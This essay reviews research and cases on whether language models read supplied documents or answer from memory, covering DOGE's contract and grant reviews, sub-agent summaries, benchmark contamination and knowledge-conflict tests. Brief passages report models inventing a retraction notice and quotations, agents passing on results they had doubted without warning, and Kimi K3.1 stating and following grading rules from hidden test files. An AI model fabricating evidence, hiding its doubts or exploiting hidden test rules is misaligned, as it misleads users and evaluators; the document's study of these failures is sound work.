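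When a model answered no, it often gave the reason that the supplied title and abstract did not mention a retraction. Titles and abstracts would not normally contain that information, so this answer can give the false impression that the model has checked whether the paper was retracted. The models did much better when the supplied text included the notice. Three articles in a separate comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models recognised this in eight of nine attempts when given the full text.

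The rest of the comparison set was 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted. The models wrongly reported a retraction in 0.11% of usable answers when given the full text, and in 0.06% when given the title and abstract. Nearly half of the full-text responses contained no usable answer, so the full-text rate leaves out many attempts.

Even such low rates matter because retractions are rare. Suppose a collection of 10,000 articles includes ten that journals have retracted. At GPT-OSS's detection rate, a model working from titles and abstracts would catch about two of them and wrongly flag about six others, so most of its warnings would be false. It would probably catch fewer than two if the retractions were obscure. The false warnings could also be convincing. One model wrote a complete retraction notice for an article that nobody had retracted, with invented details of plagiarism and mathematical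 errors.

To test whether the same models could catch bad papers by reading the full text, Thelwall asked them whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their research methods. Gemma flagged at least 97% of the articles in each of eight journals, and GPT-OSS flagged between 58% and 95%. Some of the reported errors that Thelwall checked were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and others were not errors at all. Flagging almost every article does not help identify the few that a journal should retract.

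In many cases, the decisive flaw is not visible in the paper. One of the retracted articles claimed superconductivity near room temperature. According to the journal's notice, the paper did not accurately describe where its materials came from, how the researchers made their measurements or how they processed the data. To discover this, someone has to compare the paper with laboratory records, raw data or the accounts of people who were there. Gemma correctly identified the article as retracted, but its explanation mentioned fabricated data, which was not among the problems listed in the notice.

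A model with a search tool can check the journal's page or a database such as Retraction Watch, though it may not do so. Judging originality also requires outside sources, because a paper's claim to be the first of its kind can only be checked against earlier work by other people, however fully the paper argues for it. This may partly explain why the full text did not improve the model's scores on originality at SciPost Physics.

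## What goes wrong when contracts, laws and grants are judged from memory, fragments or summaries?

A famous novel or a much-cited paper leaves some trace in a model's weights, but a contract between two private companies seldom does, because hardly anyone else sees it. Without the text, a model can recall only what contracts of that type usually say. The first few pages or a short description may not help much more. In 2025, US officials used models to help choose which contracts and grants to cancel, and the material they supplied included both opening pages and short descriptions.

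### A liability cap with an unusual exception

Suppose a chain of dental clinics pays a software company $200,000 a year to host its booking system. The system fails, the company takes nine days to restore the data, and the clinics lose $1.4 million. The company offers $180,000 to settle. The clinics' manager describes this to a model and asks whether to accept, but doesn't attach the contract.

The model has probably learned from many hosting agreements, published templates and legal guides. Hosting agreements often limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees, with exceptions for things like fraud. The model therefore replies that the clinics can probably recover no more than $200,000 and that the offer is reasonable.

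Clause 14 of this invented contract does contain such a cap, but a schedule on backups, forty pages later, excludes losses from a failure to restore data within 48 hours. The clinics can therefore claim the full $1.4 million. If p is their chance of winning in court and legal costs are ignored, going to court with the cap is worth p × $200,000 on average, so the clinics should refuse the offer only if p is above 0.90. Without the cap, going to court is worth p × $1,400,000, and they should refuse if p is above about 0.13. A manager who thinks the clinics have an even chance of winning should therefore refuse the offer, but would accept it if she knew only about clause 14.

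The model's first answer was a fair estimate for hosting agreements in general. But companies negotiate unusual exceptions because the standard wording doesn't suit them, so a model working from memory is likely to be wrong about the terms they cared about most.

Supplying part of the contract may not fix this. If the manager pastes in only clause 14, the model will give the same wrong advice and can now cite a clause to support it. A summary might accurately state that liability is limited to annual fees "subject to certain exceptions" but leave out the one exception that matters.

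### Laws that a model partly remembers

Statutes are public and widely quoted, so models remember far more of them than of private contracts. However, legislatures amend statutes, and a model may recall an old version or a commentator's paraphrase. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), an early test, found problems with both recall and reading. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme gave GPT-3 questions based on US tax law and found that it recalled the real statutes imperfectly. It also did poorly on straightforward questions about simple artificial statutes that they had written, which it could not have seen in training.

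GPT-3 is many generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. Still, misremembering a statute and misapplying it need different remedies, because supplying the current text corrects the model's memory but doesn't ensure that it applies the rule correctly to the facts.

### The first 2,500 words of a contract

In February 2025, President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, has about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined the administration's cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), on 17 March. By the next day he had written a program to label non-essential VA contracts "munchable". ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and its list of flagged contracts.

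The program ran a model on each contract twice, first to extract details such as the contract's number and total value, and then to classify the contract as munchable or not. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica notes in a companion article on the prompts that OpenAI's models could accept more than fifty times as much. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already paid for.

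The opening pages of these contracts contained only sparse summary information, so cutting every contract off at the same point tended to remove the detailed account of what the work was for. In one case the model recorded every field as "not found" and still marked the contract as munchable, assuming it was for "administrative or related support services". The contract was actually for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, which its text described as "critical safety devices".

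The program also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the model had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked an irrelevant number from the page. Longer excerpts might not have helped, since they could have contained more numbers to mistake for the contract's value. The correct values were already in public databases such as USASpending.

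The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, but that doesn't establish that the program caused the cancellations. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall, but it did not give Congress the details Democrats had asked for.

Lavingia accepted that the code made mistakes and said he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He said VA staff later corrected the wrong values and nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, praised DOGE's work as a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

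Human review could have caught many of these errors, but it is unclear how well it worked, because VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. If reviewers of the new list worked under similar limits, they would have had little chance to find a passage deep in a contract that justified keeping it.

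### Grant descriptions and a yes-or-no question

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders sued. The federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes how officials chose which grants to terminate.

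NEH staff first rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, based on its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and to other topics that the president's executive orders had targeted. On 12 March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had experience awarding grants or reviewing work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot".

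Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to terminate. He gave it the short project descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet, one by one, and asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation. According to an exhibit list from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, there were 1,162 descriptions. Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Cavanaugh testified that they read neither the grant applications nor the projects' websites, though he considered the description in the spreadsheet "thorough".

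ChatGPT classed a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes as DEI. Its explanation mentioned only the industry's influence on officials and waste management, followed by "#DEI". It also classed as DEI a study of ancient texts attributed to Moses, because the texts shed light on Jewish thought, and a plan to digitise books with movable flaps. *When DOGE unleashed ChatGPT on the humanities* (Schuessler, 2026) reports that the papers of Thomas Gage, a British general in the American Revolution, also counted as DEI.

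The sources differ on some details. Schuessler reports that the DOGE employees took the summaries from the internet, while the court found that the summaries came from the agency's spreadsheet. The American Historical Association (2026), another plaintiff, said that ChatGPT's list replaced the NEH staff's list. McMahon found that Fox combined the two lists, which agrees with Cavanaugh's testimony.

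About 1,477 grants ended up on the cancellation lists. Officials spared only about 40 from the Biden years, or roughly 3% of the total, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. ChatGPT's judgments therefore can't fully explain which grants survived. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was "a clean slate", and Schuessler quotes an email in which he wrote that DOGE also wanted to cancel grants to reduce the deficit. Given those aims, even a much more accurate classifier might have saved few grants.

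On 1 April, McDonald tried to save some of the grants by asking Fox to keep any project whose "DEI Rationale" made clear that it had no DEI component, but he added that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. McDonald didn't know at the time that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he later testified that AI was not a suitable tool for choosing grants to terminate.

### The government's defence and the ruling

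The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and cut discretionary spending. Its lawyers said that Fox had used ChatGPT only to highlight how a grant might relate to DEI, and that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification that depended on viewpoint. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon rejected this defence because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant where Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and decided against termination. The judge also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him, which is possible but nobody tested it in court. The words "at all" in the question could explain many of the positive answers on their own, since almost any humanities project relates in some way to a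 group of people.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs, finding that the terminations violated the First Amendment by penalising grant holders for their perceived viewpoints, that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the court ordered the government to rescind the terminations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else.

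The government appealed on 6 July. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, describes the appeal as still under consideration on its undated page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. On 5 August, McMahon ordered the government to set aside 2.5% of the grant money for possible lawyers' fees. The plaintiffs had asked for 15%. The order did not reconsider whether the terminations were legal.

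### Missing text or a missing definition?

The VA and NEH reviews had two faults in common. The models saw only a small part of each document or a short description of it, and they had to apply terms that nobody had defined. To find out which fault caused a particular error, one could give the model the full document with the same question, then give it the same short text with a clear definition. Neither ProPublica nor the court reports such an experiment, but some of the individual errors are easy enough to diagnose:

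| Item | Would the full document have helped? | Would a clearer criterion have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| VA contract for ceiling lifts | Yes, it explained why the lifts mattered | Probably not without more text |
| VA contracts for internet service | Probably not, the model knew what they were for | Yes |
| VA contracts valued at $34 million | Sometimes, but a public database was better | No |
| NEH grant for the history of plastics | Probably not, the description was clear | Probably |

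The model described one of the internet contracts correctly but flagged it because it was far removed from "direct patient care". A hospital needs an internet connection, so the prompt needed to specify which supporting services to protect. ProPublica found that the prompt also did not define "core medical/benefits" and gave no way to decide whether a price was reasonable.

Neither Lavingia's prompt nor Fox's defined DEI, and the omission had opposite effects. Lavingia's prompt said to flag contracts connected with DEI, but the model flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts said that such information was unlikely to appear in a contract's first few pages. Fox's question produced positive answers about a very wide range of grants. He asked about DEI directly, and descriptions of humanities projects naturally mention people and cultures. An undefined criterion can therefore lead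 to too few positive answers or too many, depending on the text the model is given.

The definition of "DEI" also determines how much of the document a model needs, so Fox could not have known how much text to supply without first choosing a definition. One of the grants was for an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. If "DEI" means any project about a minority, the title is enough to answer yes. If it means a programme to recruit a more diverse staff, the title is almost enough to answer no. If it means work that promotes a particular political view, the model would need the application, and perhaps the stories.

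ChatGPT had classified as DEI a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labourers, and another about the 1873 massacre of Black men in Colfax, Louisiana. According to Schuessler, two officials testified about these classifications. Fox agreed with both, while McDonald said that neither project was related to DEI. Nothing suggests that the two men disagreed about what the films covered, so more text about the films would probably not have settled whether they counted as DEI.

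Fixing both faults would not have made the terminations legal. McMahon accepted that some grants could fit a broad idea of DEI, but held that ending them for that reason was unconstitutional. Congress also told the NEH, in the law that created it, to support work that reflects the culture of minority and tribal communities. McMahon found no sign that Fox or Cavanaugh had read that law. If they had compared it with the grant descriptions, they might have noticed that many of their search terms matched subjects Congress wanted the agency to fund.

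### Relying on another agent's summary

A model may also rely on a summary that another model wrote. In agent systems, a main agent can ask a second agent, called a sub-agent, to read a document and report back, and may then answer the user without having the document in its own context.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a report is wrong. They asked 14 models to summarise sets of three documents, drawn from 30 research papers and 15 nineteenth-century novels. For each document, a sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary without the source text. The researchers had prepared these summaries in advance and put false claims into some of them. One summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described a system built on convolution instead of attention.

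They measured how often the false claim reached the main agent's final answer:

adoption rate = answers that use the false claim / cases in which the agent received it

On average, models adopted a false claim 40.1% of the time when it replaced one of the summary's main points, and 27.3% of the time when the researchers added it and left the true claims in place. In the replacement test, rates ranged from 22.5% for the larger of two Gemma 4 models to 61.4% for the smaller one.

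Adoption was higher for papers published after the models' training data ended than for older ones. The agents had no source text, so they could check a summary only against memory, and they had no memory of the newer papers. An agent is in much the same position with a private contract, so the figures for newer papers probably better indicate how it would treat a summary of one.

When the researchers also had agents answer questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report, adoption rose to 94.7%. The question format may explain part of the increase. An agent can leave a doubtful claim out of a summary, but it has to give some answer to a specific question, and the report may contain only one.

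Yang and colleagues inserted the errors on purpose, so these rates measure how much agents rely on summaries, not how often summaries are wrong. If 5% of real reports contained a false answer to the user's question, and agents adopted those answers at the same 94.7% rate, a false answer would reach the user in about 4.7% of cases. Delegating the reading would therefore filter out almost none of the errors. The largest models might do better, but the researchers tested them only on web search, where they adopted roughly half of the plausible false answers.

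Across the study's three tools, which also included web search and a program for running code, some agents questioned a false result in their written reasoning, or even stated the correct answer, and then gave the user the false result without a warning. Telling agents to verify what they received made them accept false results less often from all three tools, and did little harm to accuracy when the results were correct.

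A summary that is accurate but incomplete is harder to check, and this experiment did not test that case. An agent might doubt a claim that the Transformer uses convolution, because it has learned otherwise. It would have no such reason to doubt a sub-agent's report that the dental clinics' contract limits liability to a year's fees. To find the exception for slow backups, the agent would have to open the contract or ask the sub-agent about exceptions to the cap.

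## How can a test tell reading from remembering?

A correct answer doesn't show that a model used the document it opened, because it may have remembered the answer. To tell reading from remembering, a tester has to change something, such as whether the model has the document or what the document says, and see whether the answer changes.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, prove this for any set of questions in which each question comes with only one document. Suppose a model f answers question qᵢ by reading document Dᵢ. Another model g could ignore the documents and still give the same answer to every question:

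g(qᵢ) = f(qᵢ, Dᵢ)

The two models get identical scores, however long the test is. Their answers can differ only if someone changes a document but keeps the question the same. The proof is about training examples, but it applies equally to tests. A model that remembers a famous text well can behave almost like g.

### Tests that have leaked into training

Contamination means that a model's training data contain a test's documents, questions or answers. A model that remembers a famous novel may do well on new questions about it without being given the text. If its training data also include the test's own questions, it may repeat the answers.

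*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt, along with their correct answers. It reproduced 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, and 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. In one problem it kept the original's misspelling "examble".

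The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while a DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points. The 16.6-point drop doesn't directly measure how much contamination inflated ERNIE's score, because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway and may have remembered others without reproducing them exactly.

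### Asking without the document

The easiest check is a closed-book control, which asks the same questions without the document. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran this control on three tests meant to require supporting documents (*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, 2026).

| Test | GPT-5 without documents | GPT-5 with the right documents |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0% | 83.8% |
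| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9% | 82.9% |
| QASC | 75.0% | 93.0% |

On QASC, the documents added only 18 points. The model already knew most of the answers, so a search system that found the wrong passages could still score well. Liu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as developers train new models on old tests.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, adds a third condition, in which the model receives only the passages that it needs. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the available benefit a model gets from the full document:

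recovered share = (S_full − S_none) / (S_passages − S_none)

A model recovers (S_full − S_none) / (S_passages − S_none) of the benefit of seeing the relevant passages, where S_none is its score without the document, S_full its score with the whole document, and S_passages its score with only those passages. Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full document and 0.80 with the passages, but without the document one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The first recovers 0.50/0.70, or 71% of the benefit, and the second recovers 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The formula has no useful meaning if the passages don't raise the score above S_none. Xia stresses that it describes how scores change, not what happens inside the model.

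Closed-book controls can underestimate what a model remembers, because a model may decline to answer when it is unsure. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) found that asking for a best guess revealed more of what the model remembered. With this prompt, correctness reached 0.67 on questions drawn from HotpotQA but stayed near zero on questions about figures in financial reports, evidently because the model had not memorized those figures.

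A single failed attempt is also weak evidence that a model can't answer a question from memory, because its answers can vary between attempts. When Liu and colleagues built a new test, they reduced the risk of missing remembered answers by asking each question three times without the documents and rejecting it if any answer was right.

Supplying the document may also help a model recall something it couldn't retrieve from the question alone, as happened with many of the Wikipedia facts that models had stored. So part of the improvement from a document could come from memory. If a model is right both with and without the document, the control can't show whether it used the document or its memory when it had both.

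A more drastic approach is to give the model very little to remember. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on anonymised text. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a LLaMA model with 3 billion weights scored 3.8% after this training, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. When such a model answers correctly from a document, it is unlikely to have remembered the answer. But this doesn't show how a commercial model, with its memory intact, would treat the same document.

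### Documents newer than the training data

A model can't remember a book published after its training ended. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *One Thousand and One Pairs* to build NoCha, an early test on whole novels. Readers of 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true claim and a false one about the same event or character.

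One pair of claims concerns *The Tainted Cup*, in which a character named Nusis studies a "reagents key". The true claim is that Nusis can't work out what kind of portal the key opens, and the false claim is that Nusis can. The key is actually a cure for poisoning, so it doesn't open a portal.

The models received the whole book and one claim at a time, and they earned credit only if they judged both claims in a pair correctly. A model that always answered "true" would score zero, and random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o did best, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. Karpinska and colleagues report that human readers judged 97.4% of single claims correctly, compared with about 77% for GPT-4o.

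These models are now several generations old, but even a model with better scores could give wrong explanations for its correct answers. The researchers checked explanations for claims that the models had labelled correctly, and 21.7% of GPT-4o's contained errors. In one, GPT-4o quoted a sentence that appears nowhere in the novel, about a man clamping his hands around a woman's neck. So even when a model can't have remembered the book, a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that it found the right evidence.

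New books don't remove the advantage of general knowledge either. The commercial models scored 56.4% on historical fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, whose worlds a reader has to learn from the text. The researchers suggest that the models could rely more on prior knowledge when a story was set in the real world, but note that the books also differed in length and perhaps difficulty.

A new book also stops being unfamiliar once it enters a later model's training data, so Karpinska and colleagues kept most of their questions private and planned to add new books. And a test on unfamiliar novels can't show how a model treats works it remembers, such as *Beloved* or *Hamlet*.

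More recent tests on whole books take other approaches. For *SagaScale*, Du and colleagues filtered out the questions that models could answer from memory. The best score on the remaining questions without the books was 11.7%, so memory can explain little of Gemini 2.5 Pro's much higher score with the full books. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tests whether models can report a novel's plot, its fictional world and how much time passes in it. None of the seven models tested gave stable results beyond 64,000 tokens, less than half the average length of the novels in the collection that Hicke and colleagues measured.

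*RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests understanding of research papers, separates papers by date. It also argues against contamination on the grounds that newer models would keep scoring higher if memory explained the results, whereas GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5. This second argument is weaker because a newer model could remember more papers and still lose points for other reasons, such as how it writes its answers. A closed-book control would test the role of memory more directly.

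### Changing the names

Testers can also disguise a familiar text, as *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) did by replacing the names of characters and places in its book summaries. But the plot can still identify the book. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels whose main names had been replaced for another test, and the model recognised the originals and identified the changes.

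Liu and colleagues replaced people, places and other specifics throughout the question, the answer and the passage. They might swap one composer for another, for example, but they kept the steps needed to reach the answer the same. GPT-5's closed-book score fell from 50% to 1.4% on HotpotQA and from 75% to 14% on QASC.

GPT-5 also did worse when it had the right passages, falling from 83.8% to 43.2% on HotpotQA but only from 93% to 85% on QASC. It may have answered many of the original HotpotQA questions from memory even though it had the passages. But the rewriting was automatic and could have produced passages that were confusing or did not support the new answer. The researchers checked that the chain of facts kept its structure, which makes a change in difficulty less likely but doesn't rule out badly written passages.

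### Changing the answer

Entity substitution, which Longpre and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the text contradict the model's memory, whereas renaming everything is meant to prevent the model from using its memory. The tester takes a question that the model can answer from memory and replaces the answer in the passage with something of the same type. If the model still gives the original answer, that answer can't have come from the passage.

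*FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test ways of making models follow supplied text. One altered passage gives Ottawa as the capital of Australia, and another names Anthony Eden, not Winston Churchill, as the British prime minister in 1953.

For two of their three tests, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the part of each passage that contained the answer. They checked that every new answer was of the right type, and two people reviewed each passage for fluency and for a clear contradiction. Finally, the researchers removed questions that a model got wrong without the passage. If a model doesn't know what Ottawa is the capital of, a passage that says it is the capital of Australia doesn't contradict anything the model remembers. The answer "Australia" would then show that the model can find a fact in a passage, but not that it will follow the passage over its memory.

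Filtering reduced about 12,000 candidate questions for each test to 8,000, with 38% of the rejections due to insufficient memory of the original answer. Keeping those questions would probably have made the models seem more likely to follow the text over their memory than they were. Because of the filter, the results describe only questions on which a model has a strong memory, whereas it would have little or no memory of a private contract that a user attaches. Models also remember different things, so a filter based on one model's memory may not suit another.

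The replacement has to be plausible too. In one example, *LastingBench* (2025) replaces "Dubai" with "Mars". A model that rejects "Mars" may have read the passage and decided it was wrong, rather than ignored it.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 100 questions about a well-known report. A model answers 70 correctly without the report and 85 with it attached. For each of the 70, the tester edits the passage that contains the answer so that it supports a different one, then asks again with the edited report attached. The model gives the edited answer to 42 of the 70 questions.

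The open-book score of 85 measures how often the model is right when it has the report. By itself, it doesn't show where the answers came from. The model scored 70 without the report, so memory, perhaps with some lucky guesses, could have produced most of its correct open-book answers.

The difference between the two scores means that the model correctly answered at least 15 questions that it had got wrong without the report. The number could be higher, because the report may also have confused the model about things it knew. If 5 of its 70 original right answers became wrong open-book, the model must have got 20 new ones right.

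The edits give the most direct evidence of whether the model relied on the text. In 42 of 70 cases, or 60%, the model knew the original answer but gave the new one, which it almost certainly took from the report. The other 28 answers show no sign that the edited passage had an effect, but the model may not have recalled all of them. If 20 repeat the original answer and 8 are wrong in some other way, only the 20 look like memory. Even in those 20 cases, the model might have missed the passage, noticed it but disbelieved it, or found the old fact somewhere else in the report that the tester forgot to change.

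The edits show that the report can change the model's answer, but not that the model took its original answers from the report. The model might answer from memory whenever the report matches what it remembers, and turn to the text only when it notices a contradiction. Adding the 42 to the 15 therefore doesn't show that the model read the report for 57 of its 85 correct answers, or 67%.

With only 70 edited questions, the 60% is also fairly uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

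0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 70) = 0.60 ± 0.11

so the rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%.

A model that ignores the report must give the same answer for both versions, so it can be right about only one of them. If the tester gives credit only for getting both right, this model scores zero. The pairs in NoCha can't rule out answers from memory in this way, because they change the claim and keep the book the same. A model that remembered the book well could judge both claims correctly without reading it.

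### Higher accuracy, weaker response to the text

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues used paired documents to study how a model's reading changes during training. Their main test was QASPER, a collection of questions about research papers on language processing. For each question, they changed one decisive fact in the paper. An improvement of 4.2 points might become one of 2.4, or "improves" might become "degrades". They then updated every mention that depended on that fact and checked that the paper supported only the new answer. People also reviewed the pairs used for the final measurements.

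Changing a result throughout a paper is manageable, since it may appear only in the abstract, a table and a few sentences. A novel would be much harder to alter, because changing who dies in the third chapter might require rewriting most of the later chapters.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by on-policy distillation. The small model (the "student") writes its own answers, a larger "teacher" model computes probabilities for each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers also tried a version in which the student was trained on both the original and the edited paper, with an extra penalty for favouring the answer from the wrong paper.

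| Measure | Before training | Standard training | Training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Kept the original answer after the edit | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Declined to answer when the evidence was missing | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |

An ordinary test would include only the first row, and standard training would look like a modest success. The second row shows that the model also became worse at answering from a paper whose contents had changed. The third row counts only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original paper, so each column's figure is a share of a different set of questions. The model gave the original answer for both versions of the paper on about 10% of all questions before standard training and 19% afterwards.

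Training raised accuracy by 3.2 points on papers where the researchers had reworded the decisive passage without changing its meaning, almost as much as on the original papers. The trained model was therefore not simply more sensitive to any change in the text.

Memory appears to explain much of the effect. The researchers sorted the questions by how strongly the untrained model favoured the original answer without the paper. Standard training raised the share of original answers kept from 12% to 17% in the quarter with the weakest preference, and from 29% to 49% in the quarter with the strongest. The 12% share before training, even where the preference was weakest, suggests that some of these answers have causes other than memory. On a yes-or-no question, for instance, any wrong answer about the edited paper is automatically the original answer.

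Training on pairs recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that standard training had lost on edited papers, and it kept most of the gain on original ones. Standard training also raised accuracy on original papers and lowered it on edited ones with a second set of questions, taken from peer reviews, and with a smaller student model. Across the four combinations of question set and student model, accuracy on edited papers fell by 2.6 to 5.3 points. Both students were very small by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

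A much larger current model has shown similar behaviour on programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents work at a computer's command line. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that appear only in the test's hidden files, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the auditors edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

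## Which wins when the supplied text contradicts the model's memory?

Published experiments differ widely on how often a model keeps to what it remembers, as Kimi K3.1 does. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) starts from two of them. In one, models kept the answer they remembered in 47% of cases, and in the other they followed the text in 96%.

The 47% is attributed to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which used entity substitution, a method that changes only the answer in a passage. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The 96% comes from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), in which ChatGPT wrote a whole new passage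 to support each false answer. One such passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentioned a government website and a royal palace.

Both studies use the memorisation ratio, which leaves out answers that match neither source:

M = original answers / (original answers + answers from the text)

In the worked example with the edited report, 20 answers repeated the original and 42 followed the edit, so M would be 20/62, or 32%.

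Results varied more across models and question sets than the two headline figures suggest. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result on one set of questions, where M was 3.7% when the model was given two false passages and nothing that supported its memory. Under the same conditions, M was 15.8% for PaLM 2, and on a set of true-or-false reasoning questions it reached 44.9% for Vicuna-7B. Longpre and colleagues do not report the 47% as a total. Their standard model had an M of 29.5% on questions from its training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there.

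### One explanation and its tests

Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to how coherent the false text was. Swapping a name leaves clues to the original answer, whereas a passage written from scratch has no such clues. For example, one edited sentence in Xie and colleagues' study called London the capital of the USA but then mentioned the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues tried both kinds of text on the same models, which often kept their remembered answer when a name had been swapped but mostly followed the newly written passages. This is good evidence that the kind of text matters. However, the new passages also contained invented evidence for the false answer, which may have swayed the models in addition to the passages' consistency.

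Coherence also can't explain why M fell from 29.5% to 1.5% in the 2021 study, since the researchers edited both groups of passages in the same way. The difference was that the model had trained on the first group of questions but not the second. It had also trained with passages retrieved by a search system, and some of those passages did not contain the answer. Longpre and colleagues found that the worse the search results were in training, the more often a model later ignored the passage. Their models had therefore partly learned to ignore supplied passages, which makes them a poor guide to how a current chatbot behaves.

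Jeripity Venkata argues more generally that researchers have been comparing three different situations. If a model is given only one document, the document's quality should matter most. If the model has already given its own answer, or is given evidence on both sides, the result should depend on how well it learned the fact. If the instructions say which source to use, they should outweigh everything else.

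To test this, Jeripity Venkata sorted 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, into three groups by how many people view the relevant Wikipedia page. Five models received false one-sentence claims, such as the wrong director for a film. In one version, the claim came with the question. In another, the model first answered the question, then was told that a new source disagreed and answered again. In a smaller test with 100 questions, the models were told either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

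| Model | Claim alone: obscure / famous | After own answer: obscure / famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 51% |

The instructions had the largest effect by far. When told to use only the document, all five models gave its false answer every time. As predicted, four models gave up their own answers less readily for well-known facts than for obscure ones, but Gemini gave them up almost as readily for both. Llama resisted false claims about well-known facts even when it had not answered first. Some of those claims were absurd enough to reject without knowing the right answer, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the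 father of the American politician Rand Paul, but in most cases Llama knew the right answer.

The experiment did not test the prediction meant to reconcile the two older studies. Every false claim was a single confident sentence, so the experiment could not compare coherent texts with incoherent ones, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges.

The apparent effect of fame may also reflect whether the models knew the answer. Without any text, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. For an obscure film, a model's first answer was probably often a guess, and it is reasonable to abandon a guess when a document offers better evidence. Llama's results fit this explanation. In a version of the test where the prompt only reminded it of its earlier answer, it switched to the false claim 83% of the time if that answer had been wrong and 57% if it had been right.

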